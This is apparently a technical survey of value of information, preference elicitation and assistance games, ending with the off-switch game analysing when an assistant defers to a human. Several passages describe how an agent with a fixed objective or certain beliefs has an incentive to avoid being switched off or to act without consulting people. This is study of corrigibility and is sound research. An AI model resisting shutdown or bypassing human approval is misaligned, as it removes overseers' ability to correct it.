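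Suppose the nut dish is worth 1 to most guests and −1000 to a guest with the allergy, and the safe dish is worth 0. Without asking, the nut dish has an expected utility of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1000 = −9.01, so the assistant serves the safe dish. If it asks, it can serve the nut dish whenever the guest has no allergy, which raises the expected utility from 0 to 0.99. The allergy question is worth that difference, 0.99, but an assistant that maximised information gain would ask about the colour instead.

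If the penalty for a reaction were 50 instead of 1000, the assistant would serve the nut dish without asking, and the question would be worth 0.5. The information gain would still be 0.08 bits, since it depends only on probabilities. Ronald Howard criticized Shannon's measure for this in his 1966 paper on the clairvoyant, noting that losing everything on the stock market and eating whale steak for supper carry the same information if they are equally probable.

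The two scores can rank questions differently even when both questions bear on the decision. In the earlier example with equal gains and losses at stake, asking the colleague who is right 80% of the time was worth more than messaging Alice on the plane, where half of her replies are lost. But messaging Alice yields 0.5 bits, and asking the colleague yields only about 0.28. This is because moving from 80% confidence to certainty adds many bits, even though 80% is already enough to book in this case.

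Information gain is the value of information for one kind of decision. Suppose an agent must announce a probability for each possible state, and its utility is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the true state. It does best to announce its actual belief, which gives an expected utility of −H, where H is the entropy of that belief. An answer that lowers the entropy raises the expected utility by the same amount. In the colour example, the agent scores −3 if it announces one-eighth for each colour and 0 once it knows the colour, so the question is worth 3.

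*Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (Huang, Bickford Smith and Rainforth, 2026) chooses data using a loss function, which specifies how bad each action is in each state. Any loss function defines a measure of uncertainty: the lowest expected loss the learner can achieve with its current belief. This measure is entropy for logarithmic loss and variance for squared error. The best data to collect are those that reduce it most. For most losses the calculation is impractical, because the learner has to find the best action after every possible answer, but the paper identifies a broad class of losses for which a formula gives the minimum. In its experiments, choosing data to suit the loss led to lower loss on test data than existing methods did.

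There are still good reasons to use information gain. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, point out that a learner may not know its loss function in advance, or may have to do well on several. They also rewrite information gain in a form that is much easier to compute:

information gain = H(answer) − average over hypotheses of H(answer | hypothesis).

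A good question under this formula has an answer that the learner cannot predict now but could if it knew which hypothesis was true. The learner no longer has to compute a new posterior for every possible answer to every possible question.

The disadvantage is that the learner may ask about details that do not matter. Paass and Kindermann objected in the mid-1990s that most methods of the time gave every model parameter equal attention, regardless of how much it affected the model's intended use. As a compromise, *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* proposed in 2023 to count only information about the predictions the model will have to make. That would rule out the colour question if the assistant only had to predict allergies. But this method still treats all errors about an allergy alike unless the designer specifies how serious each one is.

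### Paying for labels

Kapoor, Horvitz and Basu (2007), in *Selective Supervision*, measured the costs of both errors and labels in dollars. They wanted to train a program to classify voicemail. Someone has to listen to a message before labelling it, so they set the cost of a label at one cent per second of message. They set the cost of misclassifying a message at $10.

Kapoor and colleagues' program estimates the total cost of its errors over the whole collection of messages. For each unlabelled message, it then estimates what that total would be if it learned that the message had one label or the other, and averages the two results using its current probabilities. The expected fall in cost, minus the cost of listening to the message, is what they call the value of information. The program requests the label with the highest value and can stop when no label has a positive value, although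 it looks only one label ahead.

Which examples are most valuable to label depends on how heavily each kind of error is penalized. In a simulation with two classes, when all errors carried the same penalty, the most valuable examples were nearest the boundary between the classes. When mistakes about one class were penalized ten times as heavily, the most valuable examples were still near the boundary but probably belonged to that class.

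The voicemail test used 207 messages one person had received over eight months. After requesting 20 labels, the program correctly classified whether the caller was personally close to the recipient 72.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% when it chose messages at random. The total cost of errors and labels was about $519, compared with $635 for random selection. For detecting calls from mobile phones, accuracy was 66.9%, compared with 63.0% for random selection. The method also did better on these two tasks than a criterion like MacKay's, which picks the label likely to change the classifier most. For urgency, it made no significant difference, and accuracy was 53.2% either way. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that the recorded features, such as pitch and pauses, did not separate urgent messages from the rest. If so, no way of choosing labels would have helped much.

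Houlsby and colleagues later compared their own method with decision-theoretic ones, including this one, and found that it performed about as well with far less computation. But their tests measured accuracy, which counts every error equally, and knowing how bad each error is should help most when some errors are worse than others.

### When the utility function is the unknown

In the voicemail system, the designers supplied the penalty for each error. Suppose instead that the hotel assistant is unsure whether an unwanted booking is worth −30 or −60 to Alice, and considers the two equally likely. It is 95% sure that she wants the hotel. As before, a wanted booking is worth 20, and asking her to confirm subtracts 2 from the value of the outcome.

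Booking at once has an expected utility of 17.5 if the loss from an unwanted booking is 30 and 16 if it is 60, an average of 16.75. Asking her to confirm gives 17 in both cases, so for now the assistant should ask her to confirm. If it knew the loss, it would book at once when the loss was 30 and ask her to confirm when it was 60, for an average of 17.25. Learning how much she minds an unwanted booking is therefore worth 0.25 for this trip. If asking her that also reduces utility by 2, it is not worthwhile for a single trip. But her answer will still hold next time, so if later trips are similar, the gains make up for that reduction after eight trips.

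Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, built a system that does this for a much harder decision, whether to have a prenatal test for conditions such as Down's syndrome. The tests carried a risk of miscarriage, and the right choice depended heavily on how a woman felt about each possible outcome. Doctors often applied the same utilities to everybody, and so recommended testing for all women over 35.

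The usual way to measure a person's utilities is the standard gamble. The interviewer sets the utility of the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0. The person then chooses between getting an intermediate outcome for certain and taking a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. Someone who prefers the certain outcome must value it at more than p. In a traditional interview, the interviewer varies p until the person is indifferent, then repeats the process for the next outcome. The prenatal model had 108 outcomes, so this would take hours.

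Chajewska and colleagues treat the utilities as random quantities and start from a prior, which they can learn from other patients. Their program then repeats these steps:

1. Find the best strategy under the current belief. For this it needs only the average utility of each outcome, because expected utility is linear in the utilities.
2. Estimate how much the patient would lose, on average, by following that strategy instead of the one that is best for her. To do this, the program draws many utility functions from its belief and finds the best strategy for each.
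3. If the expected loss is below a set threshold, recommend the strategy and stop.
4. Otherwise, ask the gamble question with the highest value of information, update the belief, and go back to the start.

The expected loss in step 2 is the EVPI about the patient's utilities. The program therefore stops asking questions when knowing her utilities exactly would improve the decision very little, even if her utilities for most of the 108 outcomes are still highly uncertain.

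To choose a question, the program has to pick both an outcome and a value of p. If we plot expected utility against the utility of one outcome, each strategy is a straight line, and the best available strategy traces a convex graph like the one for the hotel. Chajewska and colleagues prove that the most valuable p always lies where two of these lines cross, which leaves only a limited number of values to check. (The proof assumes that the utilities of different outcomes are independent; they use an approximation when they are not.)

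They tested the program on the utility functions of 51 pregnant women from an earlier study, learning the prior from four-fifths of them and testing on the rest. With a looser threshold, it asked an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age, and its recommendation fell short of the best strategy by an average of 0.01 to 0.04 on the scale from 0 to 1. With a stricter threshold, it asked an average of 5.9 to 9.0 questions, and the average shortfall was 0.001 to 0.015. Some cases were much worse than average, including a loss of 0.28 with the looser threshold. The questions also tended to be easy to answer, because they were well away from the point where a woman would be indifferent.

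The program treats every answer as correct, although Chajewska and colleagues report that many people give inconsistent answers to standard gambles even after training. It also looks only one question ahead. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) addresses both limitations. Its model works like the dialogue POMDPs, except that the hidden state is the person's utility function, which never changes. Each question carries a penalty and may get a wrong answer, and making a decision ends the process.

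Boutilier gives an example in which this matters. Six outcomes are arranged in a ring, and a person likes two neighbouring ones, but the system does not know which two. The liked outcomes are worth about 0.95 each and the others about 0.05. The system can choose from six decisions, one for each neighbouring pair, that produce one of the pair's two outcomes at random. A seventh decision produces a safe outcome worth about 0.75.

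At the start, each of the six gambles has an expected utility of 0.35, so the safe decision, at 0.75, is best. If the system learns that the person likes a particular outcome, two pairs remain possible, and the better gambles rise to 0.725. This is still below 0.75, so no single question can change the decision, and a system that looks only one step ahead asks nothing. But three accurate answers are always enough to identify the pair, which raises the expected utility to 0.95. With Boutilier's penalty of 0.02 per question, asking would subtract at most 0.06 from an improvement of 0.20.

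Boutilier's program found sequences of questions that solved this problem. It could choose each question within hundredths of a second because it had done most of the computation beforehand, which took hours even with only four outcomes. But it relied on a rough approximation of the value of each belief, and it often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions. Boutilier described the results as preliminary. They show that planning ahead can matter for questions about utilities, but they are weak evidence that this program was a good way to plan.

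### A common scale for possible utilities

Averaging over a person's possible utility functions raises a problem that averaging over the weather does not. These functions represent choices among gambles, and multiplying all of one function's values by the same positive number can change the average without changing any of the choices that function represents.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that Alice prefers a quiet hotel to a central one, and a 40% chance that she prefers the central one. If we give her preferred hotel a utility of 1 and the other 0, the quiet hotel has the higher expected utility, 0.6 to 0.4. If we double the utilities for the case where she prefers the central hotel, they still describe the same preferences, but the central hotel now has the higher expected utility, 0.8 to 0.6. The value of asking her also rises, from 0.4 to 0.6.

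Boutilier (2003) noted that decisions based on averages over possible utility functions are sensitive to how each function is represented, and examined when such averages make sense. *Loudness*, a note from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the same difficulty. It shows that choosing a prior over possible preferences and a utility function to represent each one amounts, in a certain sense, to choosing a single number for every possible preference. The assistant cannot learn the relative sizes of those numbers from Alice's choices among gambles, however many it observes.

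One solution is to find two outcomes that each have the same utility under every hypothesis. In the example of the unwanted booking, doing nothing was worth 0 and a good stay 20 whether the loss was 30 or 60, so the averages were meaningful. Chajewska and colleagues fix the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0 for every patient. This lets them average utilities, but it assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally to everyone. Boutilier (2002) suggests that readers worried about this think of utilities as amounts of money, which is reasonable for a bidding agent but less reasonable when one of the outcomes is a miscarriage.

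Another approach uses no prior, so the system doesn't need to know how probable each utility function is. Wang and Boutilier's *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* proposes choosing the decision whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the shortfall from the best decision for the person's true utilities. The system asks questions to reduce that largest regret. It still has to compare regrets under different utility functions, so it needs a common scale too.

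### Asking people to compare

Many people find gambles hard to think about, and few could write down how a self-driving car should trade speed against distance from other cars. It is easier to look at two options and pick one. Houlsby and colleagues model such a choice with a hidden function f that measures how much the person likes each option. The probability that the person picks u over v is

P(u over v) = Φ((f(u) − f(v)) / (√2 σ)),

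where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the amount of noise in each judgement. When the options are equally good, the person picks at random. The bigger the gap, the more reliably the person picks the better one. Since only the gap matters, learning preferences becomes a problem of classifying pairs, and the formula for information gain can select which pair to show.

Houlsby and colleagues set the scale of f by fixing √2 σ at 1. This is convenient for predicting choices, but a large gap in f between two options then means only that a person chooses consistently between them. Someone who always picks tea over coffee may not care much which one they get.

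In 2017 Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues used comparisons to learn reward functions for robots, including simulated cars. They described each trajectory by a few features, such as speed and distance from other cars, and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of them. Their program kept a probability distribution over the weights, generated pairs of trajectories, and had a person pick the better one in each pair. It selected each pair to maximize how much of the distribution would be eliminated by whichever answer eliminated less.

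Two years later Erdem Bıyık and colleagues pointed out a flaw in this rule. Suppose the program shows the same trajectory twice. Whatever the true weights are, the person is equally likely to pick either, so each answer has a probability of one half under every hypothesis. The rule counts each answer as eliminating half of the belief, which is the highest possible score, although the answer reveals nothing about the weights. Information gain avoids this flaw because it subtracts the entropy the answer would still have if the weights were known. Here both entropies are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. Information gain also tends to favour comparisons that people can answer reliably.

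Information about the weights can still have no value. If a car will only ever drive on empty roads, learning how its owner feels about overtaking won't change how it drives. To score a comparison by its value, the program would have to plan the car's driving separately for every possible answer to every candidate question.

### Questions from language models

Language models can write questions on almost any subject, so a system no longer needs a fixed list. It still needs a way to choose among the questions and a belief on which to base the choice. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) obtains both from the model itself. In 20 Questions, the method prompts the model for a varied set of guesses, discards those that conflict with the answers so far, and treats the rest as equally likely. The model then proposes several questions, and the method asks the one with the highest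 estimated information gain.

They illustrate the calculation with a game in which the target is a man born in the 20th century. The answer to "Is this person European?" has an entropy of 0.97 bits, which would fall to 0.17 if the model were told who the person was, so the gain is 0.80. Whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal is nearly as uncertain, at 0.89 bits. But telling the model that the person was Barack Obama would barely reduce that entropy, and the gain is only 0.01.

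Across a range of models and subjects, the method raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points compared with simply prompting the model to ask questions. It more than doubled the rate in over half of the setups and never lowered it. It also improved film recommendations, where the unknown is a person's taste. The results depended heavily on how the method formed its belief. On its own, even GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, often made guesses that contradicted earlier answers and became confident too soon, and both problems grew worse as the game continued. A program that computes information gain from a belief with these flaws will choose its questions badly.

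*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trains language models on the behaviour of a Bayesian agent that asks the question with the highest information gain. When the researchers left one task out of the training, the models did not carry the skill of choosing questions over to it in the way that earlier work had reported for models trained only to imitate Bayesian predictions.

Information gain suits Twenty Questions because the only aim is to identify the target. A system that has to serve a person's tastes or values must also take into account how the answers will be used. *VISTA* (2026), a method for adapting a language model to a user's values, partly does this by picking survey questions according to how much they should reveal about the user's answers to a set of target questions, instead of how much they reduce uncertainty about the user in general. It can also stop earlier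 for some people than for others, depending on how much information their answers have provided. But it measures that information in bits, so a designer still has to decide how many bits justify another question, which depends on how the information would change what the model does.

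## Why does uncertainty about the reward make an assistant ask and defer?

An agent that is uncertain about its reward function does not automatically have a reason to ask about it. With the numbers from Russell's book, the utility of Alice's hotel booking is equally likely to be anything between −40 and 60, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant cannot reach Alice, it should make the booking, just as it would if it knew the booking was worth exactly 10, the average.

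The same is true of long plans if nothing the agent will ever observe depends on θ (theta), which stands for whatever it does not know about the reward. A plan then leads to the same states and actions, with the same probabilities, whatever θ is. Replacing each reward with its average over θ therefore leaves the plan's expected total reward unchanged, so the agent can replace its distribution over reward functions with their mean. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Off-Switch Game* that this well-known result assumes the agent cannot learn anything more about its reward.

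A human who can answer or intervene breaks that assumption, because what she does depends on θ. Suppose the assistant proposes the booking and Alice approves or refuses it. Let U be the utility of the booking, and let A be 1 if she approves and 0 if she refuses. The proposal then yields A × U, and

E[A × U] = E[A] × E[U] + Cov(A, U).

The covariance, Cov(A, U), measures how much her approval and the booking's utility rise and fall together. It is positive if she tends to approve good bookings and refuse bad ones, and zero if she answers at random, in which case the assistant again needs only the mean of U. An assistant that has replaced its uncertainty with 10 treats U as a constant, so it calculates a covariance of zero and finds no benefit in asking her.

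### Hidden goals

Fern and colleagues first published a general model of assistance under this kind of uncertainty in 2007. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) describe it in full in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, where they call it a hidden-goal Markov decision process. At the start of each episode, the user picks a goal from a finite set, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open. The assistant can see the state of the world and everything the user does, but not the goal. The user and the assistant take turns, and the assistant may use its turn to do nothing. Both have the same objective, so all rewards are defined from the user's point of view.

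The model also includes the user's policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state for each possible goal. The policy need not be good, and the assistant treats it as a fixed fact about its environment, much as a dialogue system treats the error rate of its speech recogniser. After each user action, the assistant uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the goals that made the action likely. For example, when a user clicks on a folder called "Taxes", the assistant learns about the user's goal without asking a question.

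This is a special case of a POMDP in which the only hidden part of the state is the goal, which stays the same throughout the episode. Fern and colleagues prove that this restriction does not make the problem much easier in the worst case. Even when every action has a predictable effect, finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. The difficult cases in their proof are rather artificial, since the user's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help.

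They therefore also study an easier version, in which the assistant offers help with whatever it expects the user to do next. If the offer is useful, the user accepts it and both gain a bonus of 1. Otherwise the user carries on without penalty. In this version, an assistant that looks only one step ahead has an expected loss, compared with one that knows the goal, of no more than the entropy of its initial belief. With eight equally likely folders (3 bits), it misses at most three bonuses on average, however long the task. Because a rejected offer carries no penalty and gives evidence about the goal, this assistant doesn't need to ask separate questions.

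Assistants built on the general model substantially reduced people's work in two game-like environments. In a third test, an assistant that offered folder shortcuts compared favourably with a system that other researchers had designed by hand for that purpose.

### A human who can teach

If the user's policy is fixed, the user cannot choose actions in order to inform the assistant. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) changed this by making the human a second player. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from someone's behaviour by assuming that they pursue it efficiently. The paper identifies two problems with using this method to build an assistant. The first, which is easy to fix, is that the assistant could adopt the person's reward as its own. An assistant that watches someone make coffee every morning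 should learn that the person wants coffee, without starting to want coffee itself. The second is that efficient behaviour often leaves out things the assistant needs to learn. Somebody teaching a new assistant to make coffee would show it where the spare beans are, even on a day when the jar was full.

A cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game consists of:

- a set of world states, and a rule for how the state changes;
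- a set of actions for the human and another for the assistant;
- a reward parameter θ, which the human sees at the start and the assistant never does;
- a single reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, both actions and θ, and which both players receive;
- a prior over θ and the starting state, which both players know; and
- a discount factor.

This is the original form of what researchers now call an assistance game. Since both players receive the same reward, the human gains from teaching and the assistant gains from learning, although the reward function has no term for either. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) says the name includes the word "cooperative" because the human has an incentive to act informatively.

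In one of their examples, the human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The assistant then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose every value of θ is equally likely beforehand and the true value is 0.52, so the human slightly prefers paperclips.

Someone who ignored the assistant would make two paperclips, for a reward of 1.04. The assistant would learn only that θ was above 0.5. With no chance to learn more, it would act on the mean of its belief, 0.75, and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. The human does better by making one of each, which gives up 0.04 in immediate reward. If the assistant infers that she has no strong preference, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. Under the best joint plan, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55).

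Teaching adds little on average here. An assistant that could not see what the human made would produce 50 of each every time, and the two players together would average 51.5. Seeing an ordinary demonstration raises the average to 69.0. A human who teaches raises it only to about 69.3, because few preferences are close enough to the middle to need the special signal. Teaching should matter more when efficient behaviour reveals little of what the human wants. In a navigation task that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated, an expert who went straight to the best spot taught the robot little beyond that spot's location. A demonstration designed to be instructive also visited the other good area, which gave the robot a better estimate of the rewards.

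Finding the best pair of policies can be reduced to solving a POMDP because θ is the only private information in this game. If both players had private information, each might need to reason about everything the other might have seen, and the problem could be much harder. The reduction uses an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. Before the human looks at θ, the coordinator gives her a rule that gives an action for each possible value, and tells the assistant what to do. The coordinator's problem is a POMDP whose hidden states are combinations of a world state and a value of θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to prove that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief about θ, so the assistant doesn't need to remember how it arrived at that belief.

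With three human actions and ten possible values of θ, the coordinator still has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, rules to choose from for a single step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor. Because the human knows θ, an algorithm can work out her best action for each value separately instead of comparing whole rules. The method also allows for humans who do not act optimally. In the larger games that it could solve, the human taught, the assistant interpreted her actions as teaching, and the result was better for her.

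### One policy for learning and acting

In an assistance game, asking a question is one of the actions available to the assistant. The assistant has no separate phase for learning the reward and uses a single policy to decide when to ask and when to do something else. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Rohin Shah and colleagues argued that this produces behaviour that a system cannot achieve by first learning a reward function and then optimising it.

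An assistant that can wait before asking can ask only the questions that turn out to be relevant. In one example, an assistant making an apple pie may find worms in the apples, and it does not know whether the kitchen's owner wants wormy apples in the compost or in the trash. Suppose the chance of worms is 20%, the answer is worth 5 if there are any, and asking a question subtracts 2. If the assistant has to ask all its questions at the beginning, asking this one has an expected net value of 0.2 × 5 − 2 = −1, so it never asks. If it can look at the apples first, it asks only if it finds worms, and the expected net value is 0.2 × (5 − 2) = 0.6.

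The assistant also has a reason to keep options open. If the owner is out and the assistant does not know which filling she wants, it can make the crust, which every pie needs, and leave the filling until she returns. Her answer is useful only if she can still choose, so a policy that takes the later answer into account avoids steps that would rule out fillings. A system that has finished learning before it acts would pick the filling with the highest average reward and bake the pie.

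As with the dialogue POMDPs described earlier, asking and deferring follow from solving the POMDP, without being programmed in. Once θ is part of the hidden state, the reward is again a known function of the state and the action, and the problem is just as hard to solve exactly.

### Building houses in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved only very small assistance games, typically with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) took on a game based on Minecraft, in which a person builds a house from a plan that the assistant cannot see. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Each correct change to the building earns a reward of 1, and each incorrect one loses 1.

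A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm failed at this. Early in training, most blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Even after adjustments to the training, it built only about 7% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues suspected that the algorithm was struggling to use a noisy reward to learn what the person wanted and how to help at the same time.

Their own algorithm separates the two. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by searching ahead using a neural network. AlphaZero needs to know a game's rules and goal. In the Minecraft game, the assistant doesn't know the plan or what the person will do next, so its network predicts both, and the search uses those predictions. Working with the same simulated human, this assistant built 27% of the house.

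The simulated human matters a lot because the assistant learns to interpret people by practising with it. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses, sometimes alone and sometimes with an expert helper. Programs trained only to maximise reward built much faster than these people and predicted their actions badly, while programs trained only to imitate them predicted their actions well but built too slowly. The best assistants were trained with a simulated human that combined the two approaches, searching ahead but favouring the moves people tend to make. Since the simulated human stays fixed while the assistant trains, the setup is closer to Fern and colleagues' hidden-goal model than to a game between two players who adapt to each other.

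They then tested the assistant with real people. Each participant built the same house five times: once for practice, and then, in random order, alone, with the new assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper, and with the expert. Participants rated the new assistant's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with it than alone. Several were impressed by how it responded to correction, breaking the remaining misplaced blocks after a person had broken one or two.

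This is good evidence that assistance games can work at scale and that acting under uncertainty about the goal makes an assistant more useful. It is only indirect evidence about asking, because the assistant could move, place or break a block, or wait, but could not ask a question in words. The experiment also did not include an assistant trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method assistance games are supposed to improve on, because that method does not transfer easily to this kind of game.

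Laidlaw and colleagues suggest how to apply the idea to language models. Chat messages would be the actions, and θ would describe a task that only the simulated user could see. The reward would depend on whether the task was done by the end of the conversation, rather than on how a person rated a single reply, so the assistant would gain from asking about anything unclear. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) defines a conversational assistance game of this kind, with the user's intent written in ordinary language. It fixes a model of the user, which turns the game into a POMDP, and chooses clarifying questions by their value of information. The simulated users in its tests differ from the assistant's internal model of them, as real users would.

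### Reading an action as a message

A person who wants to inform an assistant through actions needs it to interpret those actions as intended. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) shows how badly this can go when an assistant assumes that people never act to inform it, and offers an easy remedy for some games.

In their example, the human and the assistant each add one block to a stack of two blocks to build one of two shapes. The first shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the human wants the first shape, but the assistant gives it a probability of only 20%.

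The human wants the first shape and puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted that shape would always do this, while someone who wanted the second and ignored the assistant would do it half the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the first shape rises from 0.2 to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one-third. The assistant still thinks the second shape is more likely, so it puts its block on top and completes the wrong one. If the human puts a block on top instead, the assistant is certain that she wants the second shape and completes it. Neither move gets her the shape she wants. This happens whenever the initial probability of the first shape is below one-third, even if the assistant assumes that she never makes a mistake.

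The remedy takes one more round of reasoning:

1. Start with a human who ignores the assistant.
2. Work out how an assistant would respond to that human, allowing for some randomness in its choices.
3. Work out what a human would do if she expected that response. If she wanted the second shape she would now start on top, since that leaves the assistant in no doubt. If she wanted the first, she would start at the side.
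4. Have the real assistant assume that it is dealing with the human from step 3.

A block at the side now means the first shape and a block on top means the second, whatever the assistant believed beforehand. The human loses nothing by signalling, because she would have been equally happy to start the second shape either way. Lazarski and Fisac prove that this single round gives an optimal solution to the whole game whenever every goal has its own signal and the human loses no reward by sending any of them. The computation is also fast, taking time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions open to each player. Many games do not meet these conditions. In the paperclip example, the human gave up a little reward to signal a weak preference.

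The method also relies on the human following the convention. With the same 20% prior, an assistant that uses the method gets the shape right every time if she does. If she ignores the assistant, she will start the second shape at the side half the time, the assistant will misread her, and the success rate will fall to 60%. The simpler assistant would succeed 80% of the time by always building the second shape. Lazarski and Fisac emphasise a different advantage, that people can at least steer their assistant because it responds to what they do.

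Perhaps the two players could learn a convention by working together many times. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. They measure how far the pair falls short of the best joint policies it could have chosen in hindsight.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the smallest possible assistance game to study whether an assistant would let a human switch it off. An agent with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent this. In Russell's example, a robot tasked with fetching coffee cannot do so if it is switched off. An earlier attempt to solve the problem by adjusting the agent's utility function at best made the agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

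In the off-switch game, the assistant can take one action, but it doesn't know the action's value to the human, U. The assistant moves first. It can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human can let it go ahead or switch it off.

| Assistant's choice | Human would allow the action | Human would press the switch |
|---|---|---|
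| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose and wait (defer) | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the human is rational, meaning she knows U and allows the action exactly when U is at least zero. Deferring then yields the larger of U and 0, while acting yields U and switching off yields 0. Since deferring is at least as good as either alternative for every value of U, it is also at least as good on average, which is the first half of the theorem.

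The second half is that deferring is strictly better than both if the assistant thinks that U might be positive and might be negative. When U is negative, deferring beats acting, and when U is positive, it beats switching off. The advantage over the better of the two is

gain from deferring = min(E[max(U, 0)], E[max(−U, 0)]).

The first quantity is the average benefit the assistant would miss by switching itself off, and the second is the average harm it would do by acting.

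In Russell's example, Alice approves the hotel with probability 0.6. If she approves, its utility is between 0 and 60, with an average of 30. As Neth sets out, deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, compared with 10 for booking at once. Deferring gains 8 because it avoids the bookings she would refuse, which have probability 0.4 and an average utility of −20.

The 8 is also the EVPI. Learning the booking's exact utility, U, would be worth no more than Alice's yes or no, because there are only two outcomes to choose between, and which is better depends only on whether U is above or below zero.

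The theorem also holds for an assistant that is already confident, but the gain from deferring is then very small. If the utility of the booking lies between −10 and 90, Alice will approve with probability 0.9. Booking at once is worth 40 and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The game doesn't subtract anything for interrupting Alice. If an interruption reduced the payoff by 2, the first assistant should still ask her, but this one should book at once.

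### A switch pressed at random

Now suppose that a faulty switch stops 40% of bookings, the same share as Alice, but does so regardless of whether they are good. Proposing the booking is then worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6, less than the 10 from booking at once. In general, a switch that lets the action through with a fixed probability p gives an expected value of p × E[U] + (1 − p) × 0. This is a weighted average of the values of acting and switching off, so it cannot exceed the better of the two.

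The difference between 18 and 6 is 12, which is the covariance between Alice's approval and the utility of the booking. An assistant in this game would have good reason to protect itself from random interruptions, such as a lightning strike, but not from Alice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress that the human's decision must depend on U, and that treating her as random noise in the environment removes the incentive to defer.

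### The same formula as for an oil well

For a normal belief with mean m and standard deviation s, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a formula that separates these two effects:

gain from deferring = s² × E[π′(U)] − |m| × P(override).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and its slope π′(U) is how quickly that probability rises as U increases. The first term is the covariance, which for a normal distribution equals the variance times the average slope. The second term is what the assistant would lose to a faulty switch that overrode it as often as the human does, where an override is a decision against what the assistant would have done on its own.

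For a rational human, π jumps from 0 to 1 at U = 0 and is flat everywhere else. Its average slope is then the height of the assistant's bell curve at zero, which is φ(c)/s, where c = |m|/s as before. She overrides the assistant when U has the opposite sign from m, which has probability Φ(−c). Substituting both gives

gain from deferring = sφ(c) − |m|Φ(−c) = s[φ(c) − cΦ(−c)].

This is Schlaifer's formula for the EVPI of a choice between a safe action and a risky one. If an assistant's belief about an action has the same mean of 10 and standard deviation of 20 as the oil company's belief about its well in Bickel's example, the gain from deferring is again about 3.96. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their reasoning as exactly analogous to the theorem that the value of information is never negative. The connection is closer than an analogy when the human is rational, because the incentive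 to defer then equals the EVPI.

The formula therefore behaves the same way in both settings. The incentive to defer grows with the assistant's uncertainty and shrinks as the mean moves away from zero in either direction. If the mean is −10 instead of 10, the gain is still 3.96. The assistant's best alternative to deferring is then to switch itself off, but it does better to propose the action in case the human wants it.

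### When the assistant is certain

As the standard deviation falls to zero, so does the incentive to defer. Suppose that the assistant is sure of U and that the human allows the action with probability q. Deferring is worth qU. If U is positive, the alternative is to act, so the gain from deferring is qU − U = −(1 − q)U. If U is negative, the alternative is to switch off, and the gain is qU. Neither can be above zero, and each equals zero only if the human is certain to make the right choice. (The 2016 preprint prints these two cases the wrong way round. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, has them in the right order.)

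If an assistant is certain the hotel is worth 10 and thinks Alice has a 1% chance of refusing it by mistake, it expects to lose 0.1 by waiting for her answer. It expects no benefit from waiting that would offset this small loss, so it books without asking. A conventional agent with a fixed reward function is in the same position, even if that function is wrong.

Making an assistant more uncertain than its evidence justifies strengthens its incentive to defer but can reduce the value it produces. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated an assistant that receives a noisy observation of what each customer wants, and whose designer can make it treat that observation as noisier than it is. The assistant produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the correct Bayesian posterior. The loss from excess uncertainty is steeper when the assistant has more actions to choose from, because it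 has to decide which one to propose, and in this game the human can veto a bad proposal but cannot suggest a better one.

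## Is deferring to a person the same as learning from them?

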